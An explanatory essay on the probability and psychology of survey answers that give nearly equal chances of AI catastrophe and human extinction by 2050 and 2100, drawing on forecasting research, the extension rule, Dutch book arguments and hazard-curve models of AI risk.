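# When nearly equal probabilities of AI catastrophe across severity levels and time horizons are coherent

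## What are equal answers across severity and time, and why do they look like worry?

Survey researchers, organizers of forecasting tournaments and journalists often ask people for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global disaster. Some questions concern a catastrophe, which here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Others concern extinction, which means the death of all humans, or of all but a few thousand where a survey sets that threshold. The deadline may be 2050, 2100 or another year. Some people give nearly the same number whatever the severity or deadline. Readers often take such *flat answers* as a report of how worried the person is, with little calculation behind it.

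A respondent might give a 10% probability to each of four outcomes: an AI catastrophe by 2050, an AI catastrophe by 2100, human extinction from AI by 2050, and human extinction from AI by 2100.

A reader expects these numbers to differ for any risk, not just AI. Anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so the 2100 figure cannot be lower than the 2050 figure, and it also covers fifty more years in which something could go wrong. Similarly, extinction is a catastrophe (unless it is so slow that less than a tenth of humanity dies in any five-year period), but a catastrophe could also kill a fifth or half of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild. The figure for catastrophe should therefore exceed the figure for extinction by the probability the respondent gives to disasters with survivors.

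Equal numbers are still consistent with the rules of probability, which only forbid a lower figure for the broader event. Taken literally, though, they imply a peculiar view of the future. Extinction by 2050 is one way a catastrophe by 2100 could happen. If both have a probability of 10%, every other catastrophe by 2100 has a probability of zero, including extinction in 2070 or a catastrophe in 2040 that half of humanity survives. A person could hold that view, but most readers will guess that the respondent has not noticed the implication. Someone who gave 8% for catastrophe by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and 2% and 5% for extinction by the same dates, would not raise that suspicion, though those numbers may be no better.

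### Judging by feeling

The suspicious reader has in mind what psychologists call *affect*. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as the felt goodness or badness of a thing, whether or not the person is conscious of the feeling. Affect arises quickly and automatically, as in the paper's example of the feeling that comes with the word "treasure". The affect heuristic is the mental shortcut of letting such a feeling guide a judgment. Dread at the phrase "human extinction" is affect, and so is the irritation with which someone else dismisses the phrase.

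*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) describes a mechanism by which a feeling could make four numbers equal, beyond just pushing them up or down. The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing something, by feeling and by calculation. Its example is a person who is willing to work three hours for $30. Suppose the offer rises to $60. A person who calculates works out a wage of $10 an hour and agrees to six hours. A person who goes by feeling considers how attractive $60 seems, and if it seems only a little more attractive than $30, agrees to well under six hours.

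Their experiments supported the contrast. People who relied on feeling reacted to whether the thing was there and hardly to how much of it there was, while people who relied on calculation responded more steadily to each increase. On a graph of value against quantity, value judged by feeling rises sharply from zero and then stays almost level.

In the best-known example of level answers, researchers told people about the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds and asked what they would pay to prevent them. The number of birds made no difference to the answers. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, where scope means the size of whatever the question is about. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that the dollar figures people give in such surveys express attitudes more than economic preferences, as do the punitive damages that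 jurors set in civil trials. On this account, the dollar figures reflect how upset people are, and 200,000 dead birds upset them about as much as 2,000 do.

The affective reading of flat answers applies the same explanation to percentages instead of dollars. On this reading, the respondent feels alarm about AI and expresses it as 10%. The alarm doesn't change much when the date is later or the outcome is extinction rather than catastrophe, so the respondent answers 10% all four times.

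This is an extrapolation from prices to probabilities, and it has another weakness. *When Is More Better?* (2005), a follow-up to the work on feeling and calculation, identifies three conditions that make people insensitive to magnitude: reliance on feeling, quantities that are hard to judge on their own, and separate evaluation, in which a person sees one version of the question without the others. The AI questions plausibly meet the second condition, since hardly anyone has an independent sense of how much danger fifty extra years should add. But they don't meet the third, because the respondent who gave four answers of 10% saw all four questions together, including the dates and severities, and people usually start to adjust for magnitude when they can compare. Either the feeling was strong enough to override the comparison, or the respondent compared the questions and meant to give equal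 answers.

### Forecasting the fall of Assad

More relevant evidence comes from people who were asked to give probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, the research wing of the US intelligence community ran a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock entered a team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events. At the end of each year, the project took the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into teams of their own.

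Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe one experiment in *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012 the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad was fighting a rebellion. There were good arguments that it would survive (well-armed core supporters, powerful allies in the region) and that it would fall (mass defections from the army, fighting in the capital). Mellers asked one randomly chosen group of forecasters how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. She ran the experiment with both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had done much of the work on scope insensitivity, predicted that the time frame would make no difference to the answers.

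He was almost exactly right about the ordinary forecasters, who gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which surprised him.

Simple arithmetic shows how strange the first pair is. If one forecaster held both numbers in each pair, those numbers would commit that forecaster to a view about a regime that has survived the first three months.

| | Falls within 3 months | Falls within 6 months | Implied chance of falling in months 4 to 6, having survived months 1 to 3 | Six-month figure if the danger had continued at the same rate |
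|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | about 2% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | about 11% | about 28% |

The ordinary forecasters gave Assad a 40% chance of losing power within three months and a 41% chance within six. Those answers imply that if he survived the first three months, his chance of losing power in the next three was only about 2%. The nearly equal answers were suspicious because nobody had identified anything that would make him nearly safe after three months. The defections and fighting had no set end date, and the civil war would still have been going on. The answers would have been sensible if there had been reason to expect one decisive battle within weeks that would leave the winner secure.

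The superforecasters' numbers imply a danger that eases a little but continues, which is roughly how an informed observer might have seen Syria. Their habit of accounting for time probably helps. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) imagines a superforecaster judging whether an African head of government will still be in power in one, two, three or four years. The superforecaster first looks up how long dictators tend to last, so the forecast depends on the time horizon from the start, and then adjusts a little for unrest at home. The same habit applies as a deadline approaches. In Tetlock's example, a 5% forecast of a deadly clash between China and Japan by the end of the year should fall to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% as the weeks run out without fresh news.

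Assad outlasted both windows by more than twelve years. After rebels had overrun Aleppo, rjfmgy (2024) asked forecasters *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?*, and the question resolved to 7 December 2024. The lower forecasts from 2012 were therefore more accurate for both deadlines. This doesn't show whether 40% and 41% are coherent together, because forecasts can be coherent but wrong, or accurate by luck despite little thought.

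The averages of 40% and 41% show that forecasters collectively neglected time, but not that any individual did, because each forecaster saw only one time window. The result is also an extreme case, since ordinary forecasters did respond to the time frame on the other questions that Mellers and her colleagues studied, though less than they should have. The windows themselves are slightly uncertain, because the book gives three and six months, while Tetlock said six and twelve in a seminar the same year.

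A more important limit for flat answers about AI is that the Syrian result can be explained without worry. According to the book, forecasters were asked how likely the regime was to fall within a stated time, but they answered the easier question of whether the arguments for a fall outweighed the arguments against. Those arguments feel about as strong for one time window as for the other, so the answer is near 40% both times. Kahneman calls this swap attribute substitution, and it can happen even to a forecaster who has little feeling about Assad. The study therefore supports the part of the affective reading that says people lose track of scope, but leaves open whether dread is the cause.

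Feeling can certainly lead people to answer a different question from the one they were asked. Tetlock describes a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams examining the remains of Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Some forecasters took the question as an attack on Israel and instead answered whether Israel had killed Arafat. Their answer to that was a firm no, so they also answered no to the polonium question. The investigators did find evidence of polonium. The best forecasters had noticed that it could have got there in several ways, only one of which was an Israeli assassination.

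In that case the feeling lowered the number, as it may for someone sceptical about AI risk. A sceptic who answers 0.1% to all four questions has given answers as flat as the worried respondent's. Taken literally, both sets of answers assign all of the probability to extinction by 2050 and none to a catastrophe with survivors in 2080. Irritation at a far-fetched story can replace a calculation as easily as dread can, so if flat answers are evidence of feeling in the worried respondent, they are also evidence of it in the sceptic.

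The forecasting evidence so far has concerned deadlines, and the nearest parallel for severity is a pair of flood questions that Tetlock uses in training. Some people judge the chance that a flood somewhere in North America will kill at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. Others judge the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake that makes a dam collapse. Every flood of the second kind is also a flood of the first kind, so the second chance cannot be higher. But the earthquake and the dam make a better story, and people tend to mistake a good story for a likely one. Human extinction caused by AI is also a far more vivid story than "more than 10% of humanity within five years", so a respondent who judges by vividness could easily rate the narrower event as likely as the broader one. Tetlock treats the flood questions, the Assad forecasts and Kahneman's surveys on the value of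 wildlife and lakes as examples of the same mistake.

### Whether AI could be different

Teachers of forecasting now warn students against this mistake. *Cognitive Biases*, a chapter of forecasting course notes, recommends making forecasts for several time horizons and checking whether they are consistent. A forecaster who did that for Syria and got 40% for one horizon and 41% for another would have had to change one of the numbers, because no fact about Syria could justify the pair. For a different subject, some fact might justify forecasts that close.

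Much of the argument about AI risk concerns *transformative AI*, which does not exist yet and would be capable enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Many people who fear it are most afraid that it will be *misaligned*, meaning that it would pursue goals that conflict with what its developers and users intend. Someone with definite views about when such AI will arrive and what a misaligned version would do may have grounds for equal answers that no forecaster had in the case of Assad.

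Three beliefs about AI might make 10% the right answer to all four questions. The first is that nearly all of the danger falls in a short period around the arrival of transformative AI, and that this period will end before 2050. The second is that an AI catastrophe, once under way, would almost always kill everyone. The third is that nearly everything depends on whether transformative AI is misaligned, so that each of the four disasters is almost certain if it is and almost impossible if it is not.

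## What must a person believe for equal answers to be coherent?

An event can never be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the extension rule and regarded it as the most basic law of probability. It follows from the axiom that the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. If an AI catastrophe happens by 2100, the first one comes either by 2050 or in the fifty years after that. So, writing P for probability:

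P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(catastrophe by 2050) + P(first catastrophe between 2050 and 2100)

Severity works the same way:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(extinction by 2100) + P(catastrophe by 2100, with survivors in 2100)

The probability of the broader event equals the probability of the narrower event plus the probability that the broader event happens without the narrower one. This last term can't be negative, so the axioms forbid giving the narrower event the higher probability. But it can be zero, so they allow equal answers.

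Someone who means exactly 10% all four times must assign zero probability to any catastrophe except extinction by 2050. If AI hasn't caused a catastrophe by 2051, that person must be certain that it won't cause one in the rest of the century. Hardly anyone believes this. People who give four equal answers more plausibly mean that the differences are small, so it matters how small they have to be.

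### Betting against reversed answers

People sometimes judge a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked other students about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, but the median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7 respectively, because words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily.

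Something similar happened in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One random group was asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group was asked for the probability that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's 2024 report, gives a median of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent need have been incoherent. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, correctly applies the extension rule to deadlines, noting that if the chance is 5% within 100 years, it is at least 5% for all time.

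Philosophers use bets to explain what is wrong with a reversed pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against them.

Suppose someone gives a 12% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2050 but only 10% to one by 2100. To them, $12 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens by 2050, and $10 is a fair price for the same ticket with a 2100 deadline. A bookmaker sells them the 2050 ticket and buys the 2100 ticket from them at those prices. The table shows the person's result, and what it would have been if both tickets had been priced at $10.

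| | 12% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | 10% by both dates |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | loses $2 | breaks even |
| First catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 | loses $102 | loses $100 |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | loses $2 | breaks even |

The person with reversed answers loses money whatever happens. The example uses catastrophe because nobody could collect on extinction. Anyone can refuse to bet, though, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the loss is sure only if people place and settle the bets. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in the 1920s, seems to have had a different fault in mind, an inconsistency in how the person values things. The 2100 ticket pays out in every case where the 2050 ticket does, and in some others, yet this person puts a higher price on the 2050 ticket. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues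 (2024) use a related "arbitrage metric" to measure how badly an AI system's forecasts contradict one another.

Equal answers avoid the sure loss because, as Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955, roughly no Dutch book exists against anyone who obeys the axioms. But the bets in the right-hand column are still a poor deal, since the person can lose $100 and can't gain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls such a set of bets a weak Dutch book. Some philosophers use weak Dutch books to defend a further principle, Regularity, which requires a probability above zero for anything logically possible. A first catastrophe in 2070 is logically possible, so Regularity would forbid exactly equal answers.

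Regularity is controversial because it seems possible to give a possible outcome zero probability without making a mistake. Suppose someone thinks a coin could have any bias and considers every bias equally likely. The probability that the bias is exactly 0.5 is then zero, even though the coin could be fair. This dispute hardly matters for forecasts about AI, because a respondent can satisfy Regularity with probabilities of 10% and 9.999% and would report both as 10%.

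### Two ratios and their product

Two ratios measure how close a set of answers is to being flat. The *horizon ratio* is the probability that an outcome occurs by an earlier deadline, divided by the probability that it occurs by a later one. For the fall of Assad, this ratio was 40/41, or 0.98, among ordinary forecasters and 15/24, or 0.63, among superforecasters. The *severity ratio* is the probability of a worse outcome divided by the probability of a milder outcome that includes it, with the same deadline for both.

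By the extension rule, neither ratio can exceed 1. A horizon ratio of 1 means that the later deadline adds no probability, and a severity ratio of 1 means that the milder outcome always becomes the worse one. The horizon ratio is closer to 1 if a person believes that the danger falls in a short period before 2050, and the severity ratio is closer to 1 if they believe that AI catastrophes rarely leave survivors.

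Take a person who gives 10% to a catastrophe by 2100, with a horizon ratio of 0.93 and a severity ratio of 0.95:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9.3% | 10% |
| Extinction | 8.8% | 9.5% |

The lowest figure comes from multiplying the ratios: 0.93 × 0.95 is about 0.88, and 88% of 10% is 8.8%. Rounded to whole numbers, every answer would be 9% or 10%. But the unrounded answers allow a 0.7 percentage point chance of a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100, and a 0.5 point chance of a catastrophe with survivors by 2100. The person also no longer has to be certain in 2051 that no catastrophe will happen by 2100. If none had happened by 2050, the chance of one by 2100 would be 0.7/90.7, or about 0.8%.

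The ratios for timing and severity can each be fairly high while their product is noticeably lower. If both are 0.8, their product is 0.64, so a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 implies a 6.4% probability of extinction by 2050. Someone who gives these two outcomes nearly equal probabilities must therefore believe that a catastrophe by 2100 would very likely happen by 2050 and very likely cause extinction by then.

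Using one severity ratio for both dates assumes that the ratio is the same for 2050 and 2100, which it may not be. The ratio between the two extreme answers, extinction by 2050 and catastrophe by 2100, is always the horizon ratio for catastrophe times the severity ratio for 2050. Suppose someone gave 8% for catastrophe by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and 2% and 5% for extinction by the same dates. Their severity ratio would be 0.25 for 2050 and 0.33 for 2100. Using the 2100 ratio in the calculation would give 2.7% for extinction by 2050, when the person said 2%.

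The escalation probability is the chance that an AI catastrophe, once it has happened, leads to extinction. The two severity ratios agree if this probability doesn't depend on the date of the catastrophe and if any extinction follows quickly. Speed matters because if a catastrophe began in 2048 and the last people died in 2053, it would count as a catastrophe by 2050 but not as extinction by 2050.

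Rounding can hide much larger differences than those in the table. When a person answers only in multiples of five, 10% can stand for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, so the probabilities behind two answers of 10% can have a ratio as low as 0.6. When a sceptic answers in whole percentages, 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which allows a ratio as low as one third. AI Impacts would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers in its survey stood for tiny fractions of a percent. A respondent may therefore give four answers of 1% only because no smaller number came readily to mind.

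### Axioms, other beliefs and evidence

"Coherent" could mean that a set of answers obeys the axioms of probability, agrees with the person's other beliefs, or, more loosely, is supported by evidence. These standards are worth separating because equal answers pass or fail them for different reasons.

Repeating one number is the easiest way to obey the axioms, since equal numbers can't be in the wrong order. Four answers of 10% satisfy them whether the respondent wrote 10% each time out of dread or worked out each figure separately.

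The axioms are this permissive on any subject. Suppose two people see a hundred ravens, all black. One becomes more confident that the next raven will be black, and the other becomes less confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both can satisfy the axioms and the usual rule for learning from evidence if they started from suitably different beliefs.

Fitting equal answers with a respondent's other beliefs is harder than making them consistent with each other. De Finetti held that a few probabilities are coherent if one can assign probabilities to further events without changing the ones already given. Four answers of 10% meet this test on their own, because a respondent could give 10% to extinction by 2050, 90% to no catastrophe by 2100, and 0% to everything else. But a real respondent already has opinions about some of those further events, and these may conflict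 with the probabilities that equal answers require.

Suppose the respondent also thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2100. Suppose too that AI can't cause a catastrophe before it is transformative. These beliefs imply at least a 3% chance (0.30 × 0.10) that the first catastrophe happens between 2050 and 2100. If the figure for 2050 is 10%, the figure for 2100 must be at least 13%. A respondent who answered 10% for both dates can't keep all these beliefs, but could raise the 2100 figure or decide that late transformative AI is less likely or less dangerous than they had thought.

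A sceptic's equal answers can also be incoherent. A sceptic might give catastrophe a 0.1% chance by 2050 and the same chance by 2100, but think transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2100, and is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If any disaster would follow soon after its arrival, the figure for 2100 should be about six times the figure for 2050, or 0.6%.

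Both conflicts are violations of the same axioms that the four answers obeyed by themselves. The axioms just need more beliefs to work on before they can expose a problem. That is why a respondent's views on timing and escalation reveal so much more than the order of the four headline numbers. (Nobody's beliefs fit together perfectly, so a sensible test looks for gaps like 10% against 13%, or a factor of six, and forgives a few tenths of a point.)

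Equal answers can be consistent with a person's other beliefs even when those beliefs have no good evidence behind them. A film could convince someone that transformative AI will arrive in 2031, that it has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that it will kill everyone within a year if it is misaligned and harm nobody otherwise. Those beliefs imply exactly 10% for all four answers, but the film is worthless as evidence for them. Conversely, a reader who thinks another person's timelines are badly wrong can still accept that equal answers follow from them. Knowing what else someone believes helps show whether they reasoned their way to an equal answer, but how good the answer is depends on the evidence for those beliefs.

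Making AI forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems often break simple rules, such as the rule that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. They took forecasts from a system built on the language model GPT-5.1 and tried several ways of making them consistent. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Using a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts removed all the measured inconsistencies but worsened the score by about 4%.

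Their best method trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before adjusting them. It improved the score by 9.3%, though some inconsistencies remained. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. These percentages don't carry over to people's views about 2100, because the forecasters were machines and the questions were mostly short-range. But the likely explanation also applies to people, since the reasons behind two conflicting probabilities may show which one is mistaken when the numbers alone don't.

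### Which answers a reason covers

A belief that justifies equality between some of the four answers may do nothing for the others. Here are three sets of answers, each with a view that would make sense of it:

| View | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the danger comes before 2050, but most catastrophes leave survivors | 9.5% | 10% | 1.9% | 2% |
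| The danger lasts all century, and nearly every catastrophe kills everyone | 3% | 10% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Only AI built before 2050 could cause extinction, but lesser catastrophes remain possible | 10% | 16% | 8% | 8% |

The first view gives a person good reason for nearly equal answers across dates but no reason for equal answers across severities, and the second does the reverse. On the third view, the two extinction answers are equal but the catastrophe answers differ by six points, so the date can matter for one severity and not for another. Someone who defends four answers of 10% by saying that transformative AI will arrive soon has explained, at most, why the 2050 and 2100 answers are the same. They also need a reason to think that hardly anyone would survive a catastrophe.

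Whether equal answers are coherent also depends on the dates and thresholds in the questions. Someone who expects the danger to fall between 2035 and 2045 should give similar answers for 2050 and 2100, but a far lower one for 2030. Likewise, a belief that any AI disaster big enough to kill a tenth of humanity would kill everyone implies nothing about disasters that kill a million people.

Extinction by 2050 is the narrowest of the four events, and catastrophe by 2100 is the broadest. If a person gives those two the same probability, then by the extension rule the other two must also have that probability. An interviewer with time for only two questions should ask about the narrowest and broadest events.

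Equal answers for catastrophe by 2050 and extinction by 2100 are much less informative, because neither event includes the other. A person could coherently give 10% to both, 17% to catastrophe by 2100 and 3% to extinction by 2050. These answers vary strongly with both date and severity, but a journalist who saw only the two answers of 10% might think the person ignores both.

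## When does a later deadline add almost no risk?

A later deadline adds little risk if the danger is nearly over by the earlier one. This could be true of AI, depending on how the danger changes from year to year, though it wasn't true of Assad in the Syrian civil war.

### Hazard and deadlines

The *hazard* of a disaster is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. To get the probability of a disaster by some deadline, a forecaster adds up the hazard over the years until then and applies a correction. If h(s) is the hazard at time s, the probability F(t) that the disaster has happened by time t is:

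F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The integral is the total hazard between now and the deadline. The probability is lower than this total because a disaster can happen for the first time only once. The difference is small when the total is small. A total of 0.10 gives a probability of 9.5%, while a total of 1 gives 63%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this formula to study whether faster technological progress makes human survival less likely, and calls the graph of hazard over time the hazard curve. When probabilities are low, the horizon ratio is roughly the area under that curve from now to 2050 divided by the area from now to 2100.

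Suppose someone assigns an 8% probability to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 and thinks the hazard is the same every year. The hazard is then about 0.11% a year over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. Only 24 of those years come before the end of 2050, so the formula gives a 2.7% probability by then and a horizon ratio of 0.33.

A constant yearly hazard can produce nearly equal answers if it is very high. Someone who expects a 10% hazard every year should put the probability of catastrophe at 92% by 2050 and almost 100% by 2100, because little probability is left to add after 2050. But if both answers are as low as 10%, the hazard must be much lower after 2050 than before.

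### Dangerous conditions and dangerous changes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. A *step risk*, or *transition risk*, comes from changing from one condition to another, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

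Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more unusual example of a state risk. If a shock returned the world to its 1924 condition, the hazard might be lower than today's, but the world would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

For transition risk, they describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which technological progress is a series of dangerous experiments, like rounds of Russian roulette. Running the experiments sooner brings the danger forward without changing the total risk. A forecaster who thinks of AI this way and learns that it will arrive sooner than expected should raise the 2050 figure towards the eventual total without changing that total.

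In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky heart surgery. A patient who doesn't have the surgery has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up over the months. The patient may well die during the surgery but can expect many healthy years if it succeeds.

Bostrom uses the comparison to discuss when to launch, but it also applies to deadlines. If the operation is tomorrow, and success would cure the patient, the chance of dying within a month is nearly the same as the chance of dying within a year. If the patient is instead on a waiting list with no date, the operation is just as quick and dangerous, but the two chances differ widely because it may not happen this month.

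The *transition window* is the period around the arrival of transformative AI in which a person believes most of the hazard lies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes such a window for superintelligence. The total risk rises steeply soon after the AI appears and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent any later one. As with the patient on the waiting list, believing in a short window justifies equal answers for 2050 and 2100 only if the person is also fairly sure that the window will be over by 2050.

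### How arrival dates set the horizon ratio

Suppose transformative AI either causes a disaster soon after it arrives or never does, and suppose its danger doesn't depend on when it arrives. Then:

P(disaster by a deadline) = P(arrival by that deadline) × P(disaster, given arrival)

Two people might both think the chance of disaster is 10% if such AI arrives. One has short timelines and puts the chance of arrival at 90% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The other has longer timelines and puts it at 45% and 80%. The table compares them with the person who expects an even hazard.

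| View | Disaster by 2050 | Disaster by 2100 | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 9% | 9.7% | 0.93 |
| Longer timelines | 4.5% | 8% | 0.56 |
| Same hazard every year | 2.7% | 8% | 0.33 |

The people in the first two rows agree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly the danger passes, but only the one with short timelines has a reason to give nearly equal probabilities for 2050 and 2100. The one with longer timelines has the same 2100 probability as the person who expects an even hazard, and should give a 2050 probability a little over half as high.

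The 10% chance of disaster multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect the horizon ratio. It may be an average over worlds where the AI is safe and worlds where it is deadly. A sceptic with the same short timelines who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% should answer 0.09% and 0.097%, which gives the same ratio of 0.93. Whether someone's answers should be nearly equal for these two dates therefore depends on their timelines, not on how worried they are.

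A short window makes answers nearly equal only for deadlines after it ends. If the person with short timelines puts arrival by 2030 at 30%, their answer for 2030 should be about 3%, a third of their answer for 2050. Someone who gives 10% for 2030, 2050 and 2100 needs to be nearly certain that transformative AI will have arrived, and done any harm it will do, within four years.

If 2050 passes without a disaster, the person with short timelines should put the chance of one by 2100 at only about 0.8%, but this is an average of two very different cases. If transformative AI has arrived and done no harm, the chance is zero. If it hasn't arrived, it still has a 70% chance of doing so by 2100, since seven of the remaining ten percentage points of probability fall in that period. The chance of disaster would then be 7%, not far below the original figure.

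The calculation assumed that any disaster follows soon after arrival. Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment of launch, because companies might improve and deploy AI gradually. He expects his conclusions about timing to hold even so, but the horizon ratio is more sensitive to this complication. If AI arrives in 2035 and its 10% risk is spread evenly over the next thirty years, only about 5 percentage points of that risk fall before 2050. The ratio is then about 0.5, even for someone certain of the arrival date.

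The other assumption, that early and late AI are equally dangerous, can also be wrong, and this time the ratio goes up if later AI is safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each additional year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On that guess, the risk would be 32% for superintelligence built in 2040 and 2% for superintelligence built in 2070.

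If the person with longer timelines thinks AI arriving after 2050 would be half as dangerous as AI arriving before then, their figure for 2100 drops from 8% to about 6.3%, and their horizon ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.72. To reach 0.93, they would have to think it only a tenth as dangerous. Someone with long timelines can therefore coherently give nearly equal probabilities for 2050 and 2100, but only if they are very optimistic about what a few more decades of safety research would achieve.

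### How far the hazard must fall

A transition window also has to end, and the next table shows what happens if some hazard remains afterward. In each row, transformative AI arrives at the end of 2035 and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster immediately. The rows differ in the hazard that AI poses in every later year.

| Yearly hazard after 2035 | Disaster by 2050 | Disaster by 2100 | Horizon ratio |
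|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 23% | 53% | 0.43 |

A remaining hazard of 0.1% a year adds more than five percentage points over 65 years, which is a large increase on 10%. For the answers to be nearly equal, the hazard has to be closer to 0.01% a year, or 1% a century.

Many technologies have stayed dangerous after they arrived. Nuclear weapons took only a few years to invent, but the danger that someone will use them has lasted for eighty years. AI could also stay dangerous, with each new generation of systems bringing its own chance of disaster. Someone who expects AI to become safe after it arrives needs a reason to think it will differ from these other technologies.

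The usual reason is that aligned AI, which does what people intend, could protect them from later AI that doesn't. In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, David Bernard quotes the researcher Carl Shulman: "Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)". Bostrom adds that aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

A later deadline may also add little risk because control has become settled by then. Bernard cites *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, for the view that a dominant aligned AI could probably resist misaligned challengers. If nobody could then build a rival, later AI would add little danger.

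Bernard doubts several steps in this reasoning. Nobody knows how capable an aligned AI would have to be to stop a misaligned one, or how much freedom people would have to give up for its protection. The aligned AI's goals might drift as new versions replace old ones. Terrorists or power-hungry leaders might gain control of an AI that does what its operators want. Aligned AI could also speed up other dangerous research, such as bioengineering.

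He concludes that people should give a low probability to the strong version of the story, in which aligned AI leads to a vast and valuable future. But that version may need as many as 18 premises, including that humanity meets no aliens and that the lives of digital minds go well. Equal answers for 2050 and 2100 don't depend on those. They also don't require aligned AI to prevent supervolcanoes or wars, because the question covers only disasters caused by AI. The doubts about drifting goals, misuse and later misaligned systems still apply to equal answers.

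Someone who takes those doubts seriously can still give fairly similar answers for 2050 and 2100. Suppose they think the hazard after 2035 is equally likely to be zero or 0.1% a year. Averaging the two rows of the table gives 10.7% by 2050 and 12.8% by 2100, a horizon ratio of 0.83. Rounded to the nearest five percentage points, the answers are 10% and 15%, so even this moderate doubt would show up in them.

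### The time of perils

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of this belief. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that civilizations with powerful technology go through a "time of perils", which some survive by learning to limit what they do with it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) examines the hypothesis that the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) is high now but will soon become very low.

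David Thorstad examines how much good people do by reducing this risk. In one example, the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the action is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life at the present level. If the risk instead falls only to 1% a century, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last fifty centuries, the action is worth about a tenth of a century, however safe the world becomes later.

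Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. He argues that people who consider the present dangerous usually blame new technology, and since future technology will be far more powerful, the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow. He then rejects three explanations of why it might shrink.

One proposed reason the risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that supporters of this idea don't explain how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Even if the world's nations united and acted for everyone, the governments of several countries would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, because those countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. He thinks a similar increase in their concern for safety would be far too small to reduce the risk as much as the hypothesis requires.

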